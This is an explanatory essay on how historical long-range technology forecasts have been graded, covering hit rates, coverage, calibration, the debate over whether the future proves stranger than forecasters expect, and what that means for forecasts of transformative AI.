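# Did past long-range forecasts foresee how strange the future would be, and what does that mean for AI?

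## How old forecasts are graded, and what counts as strange

A long-range forecast describes the world ten or more years ahead. Writers, engineers and research institutes have published long-range forecasts of technology for over a century, and enough of the target years have passed for researchers to grade them. Researchers have mostly asked how many of the predictions came true. Another question is whether the future turned out strange, meaning that it held things nobody had predicted or that sensible people had laughed at. A forecaster can do well on one question and badly on the other, for example by getting populations and prices about right but missing the strange things.

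The record of past futurists matters now because people keep citing it when they argue over whether and when transformative AI will come. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Karnofsky, who then co-ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he took up a question from the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at prediction if one does not simply pick those "famous because they got some big things right". Karnofsky judged the record good enough to take such forecasts seriously. The philosopher Véliz disagreed in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026). Responding to warnings that AI might destroy humanity by 2030, she called people's record of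 predicting disruptive events "abysmal". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts of AI itself against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Eighteen months is a very short range, but the result is evidence against assuming that forecasters of technology exaggerate.

### Who made the forecasts

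Wells (1902), in *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, complained that forecasts had almost always been written as fiction, and offered a "sincerely intended forecast" of the new century instead. Oxenfeldt (1973), in *Futurism*, dated futurism as a profession to the end of the Second World War, credited American government money, and named the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US military, as the place where many of the leading figures began. At RAND, Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, approached about 150 experts, got answers from 82, and sorted them into six panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, without debating face to face. Between rounds, its members saw where the group's dates lay and some of the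 reasons for dissent. This is the Delphi method, which forecasters still use. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper, credits the RAND study and similar work at TRW, an aerospace firm, with much of the field's early momentum. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, published a long list of expected innovations in *The Year 2000*. Popular futurists followed, among them Alvin Toffler with *Future Shock* in 1970 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 made many predictions for 2009 and 2019.

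### The unimagined and the dismissed

A development counts as strange if informed people at the time of the forecast either had not imagined it or had dismissed it as absurd, which are two quite different failures.

X-rays are the standard example of the unimagined. *Welcome to the Future*, an essay on would-be prophets, takes the example from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who named Röntgen's 1895 discovery as the first unpredictable one. In 1890 nobody had any view about X-rays, mistaken or otherwise. The dismissed are things that somebody did describe but informed people rejected. *Futurism's Track Record* gives the impression, based on wide reading rather than a count, that elite common sense in any period nearly always greatly underestimates what will become feasible. Wells gave the example of early railway builders, who kept the width of a horse cart and left passengers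 as cramped as they had been in coaches, because proposing uncramped travel would have seemed "Utopian".

Showing that people dismissed an idea takes different evidence from showing that nobody imagined it. When an idea is dismissed, a historian can find the proposal and the scoffing responses. If nobody imagined it, there is no record to find, and the only evidence is a search that fails to turn up the idea. *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (2026) lists the main features of how AI was in fact built and used, then checks which of them well-known stories anticipated. It found no work from before 2017 that clearly described the attention mechanism of the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) or the quick passage from popular chatbots to agents that discover new mathematics. A wider search might find one, so how certain we can be of this result depends on how thorough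 the search was.

A development can also be new without being strange. A qualitative novelty is a new kind of thing, rather than more or less of something already known. Wells foresaw roads for motor vehicles alone, with opposing traffic kept apart and branches crossing by bridges. Such roads were a qualitative novelty, but they would hardly have seemed strange to readers who had believed his forecast. A trend forecast, by contrast, extends a measured quantity, such as the price of computing or the size of a population. Gordon and Helmer's panel forecast a world population of about 5.1 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion, which was a billion higher but not strange.

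The RAND researchers wrote that such a study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs", and two years later Time's *The Futurists* (1966) reported that forecasters generally conceded the same. As a partial remedy, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel for breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, on the principle that necessity is the mother of invention. They drew up a list of 49 items from the replies. Wells had already given a reason to doubt this method. He argued that nobody in the Europe of 1800 urgently needed a steam locomotive, since coaches served well enough, and that the engine grew out of pumps for draining English coal mines. A list of needs will leave out inventions that develop, as the locomotive did, from machines built for another purpose.

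### How a grader works

Grading starts with extracting the predictions from the texts, and much depends on this step. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observed that most arguments about the subject are anecdotal, with believers listing forecasts that look prescient and sceptics listing failures. Karnofsky tried to avoid this by choosing three men famous for their fiction, Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and grading only their non-fiction. Arb Research, the consultancy that did the work, gathered 475 files, about a third of what the three had published outside fiction, and searched them by pattern-matching and by eye for every prediction that touched on technology.

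Next, the grader has to decide what each prediction means. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to interpret. Muehlhauser contrasts it with the RAND study's forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Gordon and Helmer found that wording affected their own experts' answers. They asked the automation panel when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 1985 to 2025. When they added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions, the range shrank to 1984 to 2000, though they admitted that rewording did not reliably help elsewhere. Graders still disagree about such meanings decades later. A commenter on Karnofsky's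 essay objected to Arb's marking as wrong Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The prediction was right if space travel means putting a person in orbit, which happened twelve years later, but wrong if it means carrying ordinary passengers, which had not happened by the end of the fifty years.

Forecasts that were nearly right are hard to grade. Wells imagined an English citizen reading in 1910 of many thousand miles of motor roads already open in America and Germany. The roads came, but decades late, so it is unclear whether the forecast counts as a hit. Arb put ambiguous cases and near-misses in a separate category. It judged 23 of Asimov's predictions correct, 29 incorrect and 14 ambiguous. His hit rate, the share of his predictions that came true, is 44% if the ambiguous cases are left out, 35% if they all count as failures and 56% if they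 all count as successes.

A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Graders can account for difficulty by comparing the forecaster's score with a baseline, such as a simple rival method or contemporary opinion. Muehlhauser suggests polling educated people when the forecast is made, or drawing a straight line through past data. If a question has a fixed set of answers, the baseline can be random guessing. Someone guessing at random whether a country's borders will expand, contract or stay the same should be right a third of the time. Old forecasts seldom came with baselines, so Arb instead rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for things already generally known, to 5, for a prescient prediction with no trend to go on. Any predictions of something qualitatively new should be at the top of that scale. But the scorers were working half a century later and had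 to guess what had been obvious when the predictions were made.

Guessing of that kind invites hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. A grader who knows about the internet may recognise it in a vague sentence about data storage and award a hit that the author may not have earned. The same grader may also find it hard to believe that a familiar thing was ever strange, and so undercount the surprises. To avoid this bias, the predictions and the rules for judging them should be fixed before anyone knows the outcome. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) requires this even for forecasts of a few years. It distinguishes sealed predictions from retrospective tests, in which researchers run a method on old data and check the results against later years that have already happened. Only a retrospective test is possible for the forecasts of 1901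 or 1964.

Calibration differs from accuracy. It is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence and badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts. The RAND panel on war gave a median chance of 10% for another major war within ten years, and none came, but a single decade without one can't show whether 10% was the right figure.

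### Four outcomes and two scores

All of this grading starts from what forecasters wrote down, so it misses whatever they left out. Those omissions matter most when asking whether forecasters foresaw how strange the future would be. Suppose a forecaster makes 40 predictions and 20 come true, while 80 important developments occur over the same period, including those 20.

| | Happened | Did not happen |
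|---|---|---|
| **Predicted** | 20 | 20 |
| **Not predicted** | 60 | no meaningful count |

The top row gives a hit rate of 20 out of 40, or 50%. Coverage is the share of important developments that someone (here, the only forecaster) had predicted. In the left-hand column, that is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The bottom right-hand cell has no useful number because an unlimited number of things were never predicted and never happened.

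The two scores can vary independently. A cautious forecaster who made five safe predictions and got them all right would have a hit rate of 100% and a coverage of about 6%. A reckless one who made 400, of which 60 came true, would have a hit rate of 15% and a coverage of 75%. The forecaster in the table has both faults, having predicted 20 wonders that never came and missed 60 developments that did. This can happen because the false predictions and the omissions concern different subjects. Forecasters make many predictions about whatever excites their own period. The RAND study considered 48 possible developments in space and 25 in automation, and its summary for 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon. A reader can find failed predictions like the Moon base on the study's own list, but finding omissions requires starting from what happened and checking whether it was forecast.

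Researchers who try to spot emerging scientific topics use the critical success index, which penalises both faults. It divides correct predictions by the sum of correct predictions, false alarms and misses. The invented forecaster scores 20 out of 100, or 20%. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* reports that an American intelligence research programme set a pass mark of 25%, and that one forecasting effort with a three-year horizon passed in six domains out of nine. The invented forecaster would fail despite being right half the time. But those researchers could count their misses because they had a closed list of about 100,000 clusters of papers. Nobody has such a list for the twentieth century, and making one would require deciding which developments were important and whether to count the internet as one development or twenty.

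Scenarios fit the table least well. A scenario is a connected story of how the future might go, with or without a probability attached. Kahn made scenarios popular, and people who used them could fairly say that they had predicted nothing. Oxenfeldt found that futurists completely rejected accuracy as a test, partly because they described some futures in the hope of preventing them. He also thought that however many futures they described, they would probably miss the one that happened. Saying that scenarios aren't predictions doesn't answer this second criticism, which is about the range of futures they cover.

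There are three competing views of the record. The first is that the future is stranger than forecasters expect, because informed people had not imagined, or had refused to believe, much of what mattered most. The second is that forecasters promise more change than arrives, and that daily life has changed far less than they predicted. The third is that the record is fair but hard to interpret, because a respectable share of forecasts came true but we know too little about how difficult they were, how confident the forecasters were and what they missed to judge the record more harshly or more kindly.

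## The view that the future is stranger than forecasters expect

Arthur C. Clarke made the classic case for this view in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He thought earlier prophets had gone wrong mainly by declaring things impossible. A student reviewer similarly wrote in The Harvard Crimson's *The Shape of the Future* that most recent predictions looked "unaccountably timid" in retrospect.

### Clarke's two failures

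Clarke said that a forecaster suffers a failure of nerve when he has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. He saw this failure in the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible when George Cayley, Octave Chanute and others had already written down the basic facts of aeronautics. He also saw it in the distinguished scientists who made fun of would-be astronauts years after Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, Robert Goddard and Hermann Oberth had worked out the equations of space travel.

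A failure of imagination occurs when a forecaster doesn't allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's first example, in the chapter that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* reprints, is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn the chemistry of the heavenly bodies. Astronomers later used the spectroscope to work out what stars are made of from their light. Clarke's second example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who knew more about the atom than anyone and mocked people who hoped to harness its energy. Rutherford had not allowed for a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start, as uranium fission does. Physicists ran the first chain reaction five years after his death.

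Clarke classed Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as a failure of imagination, but Rutherford could only mock the idea because other people had already imagined it. Comte, too, had to conceive of studying the chemistry of the stars in order to rule it out. Of Clarke's main examples, X-rays are the most likely to have been something nobody had imagined. Most of his evidence therefore concerns ideas that people rejected, and that a bolder or luckier forecaster could have backed.

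Some of the rejections would have been well argued. Clarke imagined telling a scientist in 1890 that two pieces of uranium 235, brought together, would release as much energy as burning ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist would have answered that energy must come from a source such as a chemical reaction or a compressed gas, and that the most powerful chemical reaction gave less than a millionth as much. This was a good answer given the physics of 1890, and more thought would not have improved it.

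Charles Babbage's computer fits Clarke's argument less well. By Clarke's account, Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819, but nobody could then cut gears precisely enough to build his analytical engine. In 1842 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, told the British government that the engine was "worthless". A dozen years after Babbage's death, a biographer wrote that it would doubtless remain a theoretical possibility forever. The biographer was wrong, but anyone who had bet in 1842 against working computers within fifty years, or even ninety, would have won. A forecast that dismisses a sound idea can therefore be correct for the whole period it covers.

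### Inventions that would have baffled a genius

Clarke divided modern machines into those that the great minds of the past could have understood and those they could not. He thought Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin would be astonished by the workmanship of a diesel engine, a car, a steam turbine or a helicopter, but would soon see how it worked. They would not understand a television set, an electronic computer, a nuclear reactor or a radar installation, because they had no concept of an electron beam or a splitting atom.

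Clarke also published a table of inventions in two columns, expected and unexpected. The car is among the expected inventions, since anyone could picture a carriage without a horse, though picturing what mass car ownership would do to cities was much harder. Atomic fission is among the unexpected. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, Clarke sorted the inventions with a "perplex the ancient" test, asking whether a brilliant inventor of the past would grasp an invention's basic function and workings or be completely confounded. As far as Kelly knew, Clarke had not searched old books for the earliest mention of each one. Teleportation easily counts as expected under this test, because Benjamin Franklin could follow the idea of vanishing here and appearing there, even though nobody knows how to do it.

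This tests whether people could have understood an invention, not whether anyone forecast it. Teleportation counts as expected, though it has not been invented. The electronic computer counts as baffling, yet Babbage described a machine with the same purpose more than a century earlier. The electronics would have puzzled Franklin, but a forecaster who wrote only that machines would one day do all mathematical calculation would have been right without knowing anything about electrons. In the thirteenth century, the friar Roger Bacon similarly described fast ships steered by one man, chariots that needed no animals, flying machines and devices for walking on the sea bed, without knowing how to build them.

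Kelly extended the table to the 45 years after Clarke's book and admitted that his choices were subjective. He counted genetically modified crops as expected, because they are plant breeding by another method, and DNA fingerprinting as unexpected, because the concepts behind it would take so long to explain. He counted the World Wide Web as expected, because people had long wanted a universal library and answer machine. Others treat the internet as the standard example of something forecasters missed. A talk Clarke gave in about 1970 on life in 2001 supports Kelly's choice, since it described home consoles with a screen and keyboard, plugged into a "global electronic library". Kelly thought virtual reality had no good analogy, but someone else could say that it resembles a dream and would have puzzled nobody.

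His explanation of the pattern is more useful than the sorting. Following a suggestion from the computer designer Danny Hillis, Kelly proposed that people expect an invention when they can picture it. Radar, atomic power and quantum computers surprise us because they work through forces that nobody can see. Even a pill that made people invisible would hardly surprise anyone, because everyone can picture swallowing a pill. If Kelly is right, the biggest surprises to come will also depend on invisible forces. Someone could test this by sorting proposed inventions now and checking later which ones surprised people.

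Clarke's evidence is weaker because so much of it comes from one episode in the history of physics. Between the discovery of X-rays in 1895 and about 1930, physicists discovered radioactivity and the structure of the atom, and developed relativity and quantum theory. Clarke quoted the chemist James Conant, who thought this period different in kind from earlier scientific revolutions. If the period was exceptional, it is a poor guide to how many surprises forecasters should expect in an ordinary half-century. Clarke could fairly reply that the foundations of physics seemed secure in 1890, and nobody knew an exceptional period was about to begin.

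Forecasters still made large mistakes once the revolution was under way. In the 1920s a London publisher commissioned a series of short books on the future from leading pundits. Times Higher Education's *Galactic gadgetry* (1995) recalls predictions that physics would reach its limits, atomic energy would prove impossible, and films would remain silent. Another prediction was that giant flying boats with twenty engines would cross the oceans at a top speed of 100 miles an hour. It was right that aircraft would cross oceans but far too low on their speed. The reviewer picked these examples because they are funny, though, so they don't show how accurate the series was as a whole.

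### Why people might expect too little

Clarke blamed cowardice and too much learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, looked for causes in ordinary psychology in two essays from 2007. He began with people's habit of judging a claim by how much it resembles what they already know. The habit usually works, since most things that sound absurd are false. It fails when someone understands the underlying law. A helium balloon rises, for example, even though that looks odd to a person who has only seen things fall. The habit can also fail when good abstract evidence supports a conclusion that sounds wrong, and it fails when appearances themselves change, which Yudkowsky thought they generally do over fifty years.

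One of his examples is the radio inventor Lee de Forest. In 1913 American prosecutors accused de Forest of fraud, partly because he had told investors that radio could carry the human voice across the Atlantic within a few years. The prosecutors called this "absurd". Engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris in 1915.

Yudkowsky then asked why people keep the habit even after living through change. His most original suggestion is that they read history as a series of steps towards normality. Nearly everyone used to be a peasant, and women could not vote. Most people in rich countries today are not peasants and can vote, which seems normal to those who grew up with it. They see odd conditions give way to familiar ones and conclude that the world gets less absurd over time. To correct for this, Yudkowsky recommended imagining the changes in reverse. Someone who woke up tomorrow as a peasant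 farmer, without any electrical appliances, would find it bizarre, and he thought the real future would feel at least that strange even if it was much nicer. He added that readers blame the people of the past for their odd customs, such as burning cats for entertainment, and so fail to notice how different the times were.

People may also underestimate how strange the future will be because they imagine too few changes at once. Yudkowsky suspected that they imagine a single change no bigger than the biggest in their own lifetime, just as people who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Novelists make this worse, because one or two departures from the familiar make a good story and twenty would confuse the reader. In reality, many developments arrive together and affect each other.

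Hindsight bias misleads forecasters as well as the people who grade their forecasts. After an event, the causes that mattered stand out, but people at the time were looking at many other factors too. The past therefore seems to have been predictable, and this makes the future seem predictable as well.

Psychologists have good experimental evidence for hindsight bias. Yudkowsky only suspected the other mechanisms, and he mostly took for granted the pattern they were meant to explain. He also doubted Ray Kurzweil's popular rival explanation, that people expect change to continue at its past rate while technology actually speeds up. Yudkowsky agreed that technology speeds up over thousands of years, but pointed out that people probably notice proportional changes. A 20% faster computer feels like the same improvement whether the old one was slow or fast, so someone who expects the next decade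 to feel like the last one could be about right.

He still thought some things were impossible. He wrote that none of the twentieth century's absurdities had violated the conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. A reader objected that nuclear reactions do violate the law as people understood it in 1850, and that physicists saved it by counting mass as a form of energy. Clarke's scientist of 1890 would have used this same law to reject the atomic bomb. Established laws are a better guide than a sense of the absurd, but forecasters can still misapply them if they don't know about a source of energy.

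### Whether anyone can predict new knowledge

Two philosophers argued that some of the future is logically impossible to predict, however brave or imaginative the forecaster. Karl Popper argued against historicism, the belief that scholars can discover laws of history and use them to predict its next stages. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, that no scientific theory could make this possible, and that historicism therefore fails.

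The argument depends mainly on its second step. Popper defended it briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known exactly what the internet would be and how it would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper conceded that this was not a proof. He later published a longer argument that no scientist or calculating machine can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

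Alasdair MacIntyre made a related argument about concepts in *After Virtue* (1981). The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* retells his example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts that people will invent the wheel. To do so, the forecaster has to explain what a wheel is, and by then has invented it. Ballor's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that predicting radical conceptual innovation is "conceptually incoherent". MacIntyre also listed three sources of unpredictability that make history hard to forecast even when nobody invents anything: people can't predict some of their own future choices, they try to outguess each other as players do in a game, and trivial accidents can have large effects.

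Both arguments still allow many kinds of forecast. Popper said he had refuted only predictions of developments that depend on the growth of knowledge, and that an economist could still predict what would happen under given conditions. MacIntyre accepted that people can make modest predictions and need them to plan their lives. Neither argument rules out forecasts about an idea that someone has already had. Once Babbage had described his engine, the remaining questions were whether and when anyone would build one, and a forecaster could have a view on those without inventing anything.

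Someone can predict an invention without inventing it by describing what it will do and not how it will work, as Bacon did with flying machines. Ballor notes that many successful products combine familiar ideas, and cites a speech in which Bill Gates forecast speech recognition, tablets that read handwriting and touch-screen surfaces. None of these was radically new, and all of them are now ordinary. Ballor adds that forecasters can expect radical innovations even though they can't know what the innovations will be.

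So the logical argument applies only to developments that were both unimagined and radically new. No list drawn up in advance can contain these in any detail, so coverage must fall short of 100%. But they could make up 1% of what mattered or half of it, and the argument is consistent with either. The argument also risks becoming true by definition, since whenever somebody predicts an invention in detail, a defender of MacIntyre can reply that the concept must not have been radically new.

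### Did dismissal do worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky's boldest claim was that, over the last few centuries, people who dismissed ideas as absurd would have predicted better by saying "I don't know" and spreading their belief evenly over the possibilities, which is called maximum entropy. Since this is a claim about scores, we can calculate what it would take for it to be true.

The usual way to score probabilities of this kind is the logarithmic score, which sets the penalty at minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gives an idea a 1% chance of coming true gets a penalty of about 0.01 if it fails (−ln 0.99) and about 4.6 if it comes true (−ln 0.01). Someone who says 50% gets 0.69 either way. Lower totals are better, and forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they really believe.

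In this example, educated people call ten ideas absurd, by which they mean that each has a 1% chance. The table compares their total penalty with those of a person who gives every idea 10% and a person who says "I don't know", or 50%, every time.

| Ideas that come true, out of ten | Saying 1% | Saying 10% | Saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
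| 3 | 13.9 | 7.6 | 6.9 |

If one dismissed idea in ten comes true, the scoffers' total penalty is 4.7, still lower than the 6.9 for people who say 50%. If two come true, the scoffers' penalty rises to 9.3, and they do worse. In general, if a share *f* of dismissed ideas comes true, the scoffers' average penalty per idea is 4.605*f* + 0.010(1 − *f*). This equals the 0.693 penalty for saying 50% when *f* is about 0.149, so Yudkowsky's claim holds only if more than about 15% of dismissed ideas come true.

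The threshold depends on what probability people meant by "absurd." If they meant one chance in a thousand, they lose if 10% of the ideas come true. If they meant a 5% chance, the threshold rises to 22%. Anyone who gives an idea zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

Giving every absurd-sounding idea a 50% chance is also a very weak alternative to dismissing them all, because it means expecting five in ten to come true, which hardly anybody believes. Saying 10% is more sensible, and it beats scoffing once about 4% of the ideas come true. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay made this comparison. If one dismissed idea in ten comes true, the scoffers lose far more by being overconfident about that one than they gain on the other nine. Showing that people who call ideas absurd are too confident takes much less evidence than showing that they would have done better to say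 50%.

The arithmetic also shows that the future can be strange even if people were right to doubt each strange idea. Suppose there are 100 absurd ideas, each with an independent 1% chance of coming true. It is right to bet against each one, but the chance that at least one comes true is 63%. With 1,000 such ideas, about ten should come true. A historian who finds ten ridiculed ideas that succeeded therefore cannot conclude that anyone's judgement was bad without also knowing how many ideas were ridiculed.

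### The surprises people remember

The main objection in the comments under the essay was selection bias. The critic agreed that scoffers had been wrong about the things that looked absurd a hundred years ago and then happened, but called these a "highly self-selected sample". People remember the laughter at the Wright brothers because the brothers went on to fly. Another reader cited Carl Sagan's remark that people also laughed at Bozo the Clown, which makes the point that ridicule is not evidence that an idea is right.

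To see how large the distortion could be, suppose that educated people in 1900 dismissed 1,000 ideas and 20 came true. Popular histories might cover those 20 and only five of the failures, such as perpetual motion machines. Their readers would then think that 20 of 25 dismissed ideas succeeded, or 80%, when the true share was 2%. If the people who dismissed the ideas had given each a 1% chance, their average penalty would be 0.10, against 0.69 for people who said 50%.

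The critic also recalled a list of predictions from 1900, of which maybe half had come true. That list doesn't settle the matter, because it contained predictions that somebody had believed and published. Testing Yudkowsky's claim would require a list of ideas that informed people rejected at the time, chosen without regard to which ones succeeded. Nobody seems to have made one. In a later comment, the critic said he had only meant that surface implausibility is some evidence against a claim, and he agreed that it could never by itself justify near-certainty about the distant future.

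The best reply to the objection comes from forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected before the outcomes were known. He gathered 82,361 predictions from 284 experts in politics, economics and related fields, according to a review of his later book, *Superforecasting*. Because he fixed the questions in advance, nobody could pick out the memorable failures afterwards. Events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15% of the time, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019).

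This is almost exactly the break-even figure. If the experts meant 1%, their average penalty on these events was 0.70, slightly worse than the 0.69 for saying 50% each time. But Tetlock's questions usually offered three possible outcomes, and for those "I don't know" means giving each outcome a third. Compared with that answer, the break-even share is about 10%, so the experts did clearly worse. At least this group of informed people would have scored better by saying "I don't know" than by ruling things out, and selective memory can't explain the result. They were still right 85% of the time, which is far more reliable than Clarke would have guessed. His First Law holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, "he is very probably wrong".

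The same study supports this view less than it first seems to. About 27% of the events that the experts called sure things failed to happen. If "sure" meant 99%, their average penalty on these events was about 1.25, much worse than on the events they had ruled out. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. The experts were overconfident both when they ruled events out and when they predicted them, and more so when they predicted them.

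The questions were also very different from whether X-rays were possible. They were mainly about geopolitics and came due within one, three or five years, according to *Long range subjective probability*, which adds that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The fall of a government that experts called safe is a familiar kind of surprise. Over fifty years, more of the things experts dismiss should happen, because there is more time for them to happen. But people can also imagine far more impossible machines than impossible election results, and most of those machines will stay impossible. It is therefore still unknown whether the share of dismissed long-range technologies that eventually arrive is above 15% or far below it.

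Defenders of the view also reply that counting ideas is the wrong measure. The logarithmic score gives the same penalty for wrongly dismissing nuclear weapons as for wrongly dismissing a new kind of umbrella. A skeptic could be right about 980 ideas out of 1,000 and still be useless as a guide to the century if the other 20 included atomic power, flight and the computer.

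## The view that forecasters promise more change than arrives

Many forecasters have made the opposite mistake from the scoffers, predicting dramatic changes that never came. If this mistake is more common than scoffing, we should expect less upheaval than today's forecasts describe.

### What the 1960s expected of the year 2000

In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) argued that forecasters promise more change than arrives. His example was Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of changes that would "almost certainly" occur before the end of the century. He thought they had done well on electronics, where they expected high-speed data processing, fax machines, instant credit and banking systems, and perhaps two-way pocket phones. Outside electronics, he found that very little had happened. People did not own flying platforms, hibernate, programme their dreams or live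 in colonies under the sea, and no artificial moons lit the cities.

Kay thought Kahn and Wiener went wrong by expecting progress to continue at its old pace. In 1939 people normally crossed the Atlantic by liner. By 1969 a jet took six hours, and in 1999 the flight took just as long, though the seats were more comfortable. Anyone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more than arrived, and would have expected too little only in electronics.

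This was one man's reading of a list that other researchers have since scored item by item. Kay's evidence on productivity doesn't depend on which predictions he noticed. He considered productivity growth the best single measure of technological change, and in the United States and most other developed countries productivity rose less in the 25 years after 1970 than in the 25 years before. But productivity measures how much people produce, so it can't show whether the period's inventions were new in kind. The electronics exception is also very large. Even in electronics, Kahn and Wiener imagined people using terminals connected to a giant central computer, and missed the miniaturisation that gave people their own computers.

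### Grading the famous futurists

In 2022 the engineer Dan Luu tried to measure how often well-known futurists had been right. He had been reading predictions about the next 10 to 50 years and wanted to know which prediction methods had worked. To avoid picking favourites, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, dropped a few who had made hardly any predictions he could grade, and read older work by the rest.

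Luu graded predictions as written. A near miss counted as a miss, and a prediction that two things would happen failed if only one of them did. He ignored statements that something "may" happen, because they are true whatever happens. But he gave credit when a prediction came true for a reason the forecaster had not expected.

| Forecaster | What Luu graded | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Wikipedia's list of his predictions for dates up to 2019 | 4 of 59 (7%) |
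| Michio Kaku, physicist | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business futurist | The introduction and first chapter of *Futurewise* (1998) | 8 of 79 (10%) |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | Nine predictions from 2004, mostly for the next 5 to 10 years | 4.5 of 9 (50%) |

Luu could not compare most of the other futurists in this way. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, who wrote the bestseller *Megatrends*, were too vague to score. The physicist Gerard O'Neill and the social planner Jacque Fresco wrote mostly about dates still to come, and Luu found too few predictions by the designer Buckminster Fuller to rate him. None of the predictions he could check from O'Neill, Fresco and Fuller had come true. O'Neill, for instance, had expected many space colonies by about 2010.

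Yegge was not on Wikipedia's list. Luu chose him from memory because he wanted to compare the futurists with someone who had been right. He admitted that this could bias the comparison, but said Yegge had kept being right after Luu first noticed him. Nine predictions are very few, though, and most of them looked less than ten years ahead. Yegge also predicted moderate changes, while the futurists predicted revolutions. The gap between 50% and 10% is therefore weak evidence of how much better an engineer would do at the futurists' own task. The differences among the futurists mean even less, since two more hits would have brought Kurzweil level with Dixon.

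The low scores are more convincing, because Kurzweil or Dixon would reach 50% only if Luu had misjudged dozens of their predictions. But people become well-known futurists partly by making exciting promises, so the scores may not apply to quieter experts. Luu also rejected Karnofsky's more favorable reading of the record.

### Exponential curves and big ideas

Luu blamed many of the failures on the futurists' use of exponential curves in almost every subject. A small mistake about such a curve becomes a large one over decades. A quantity that doubles every 15 years will be 16 times as large after 60 years. If it doubles every 20 years instead, it will be only eight times as large, and if growth stops after the first 15 years, it will only have doubled.

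Toffler's *Future Shock* emphasized how quickly the speed of travel had risen. People had travelled at 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938 and 800 by 1958, and rockets soon reached 4,000. Toffler gave no figure for the future but clearly implied that speeds would keep rising. For ordinary passengers, they were about to stop rising, as Kay's example of the Atlantic crossing shows. Luu thought Toffler was remarkably prone to choosing trends that were nearly over.

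Kurzweil went further and expected growth to speed up. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining "almost a half a year every year" of life expectancy. He thought that within ten years they would gain more than a year every year, so their remaining life expectancy would never run out. Luu found that the real gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from places catching up with the longest-lived populations. Extending the American rate in a straight line would have predicted a gain of two years by 2011.

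A forecaster can also predict a trend correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper, and inferred that homes in rich countries would have many lines by 2005. People bought mobile phones instead, which he had also predicted.

Another common error was to apply one big idea to every subject. Kaku's was quantum physics. He thought fibre optics would survive because he counted them as quantum devices, and that microprocessors, which he did not count as quantum devices, would be obsolete by 2020. Fresco put his faith in computers and the scientific method. In 1969 he wrote that within ten years automation could probably give Americans a guaranteed income of $100,000 a year in return for working three hours a week for five years. Pessimists made the same kind of error. Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds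 of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

Luu's third complaint was that most futurists knew too little about their subjects. Around 2000, many assumed that computers would keep getting faster at the old rate or better, even though undergraduate courses already taught that chip designers were running into trouble. Dixon rightly predicted that software would always have bugs, but he thought this was because programmers would always be rewriting it for new chips, which causes almost no bugs. By contrast, Luu admired memos from the 1990s in which Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software and matter more than any operating system. He could not score the memos because their predictions had no dates.

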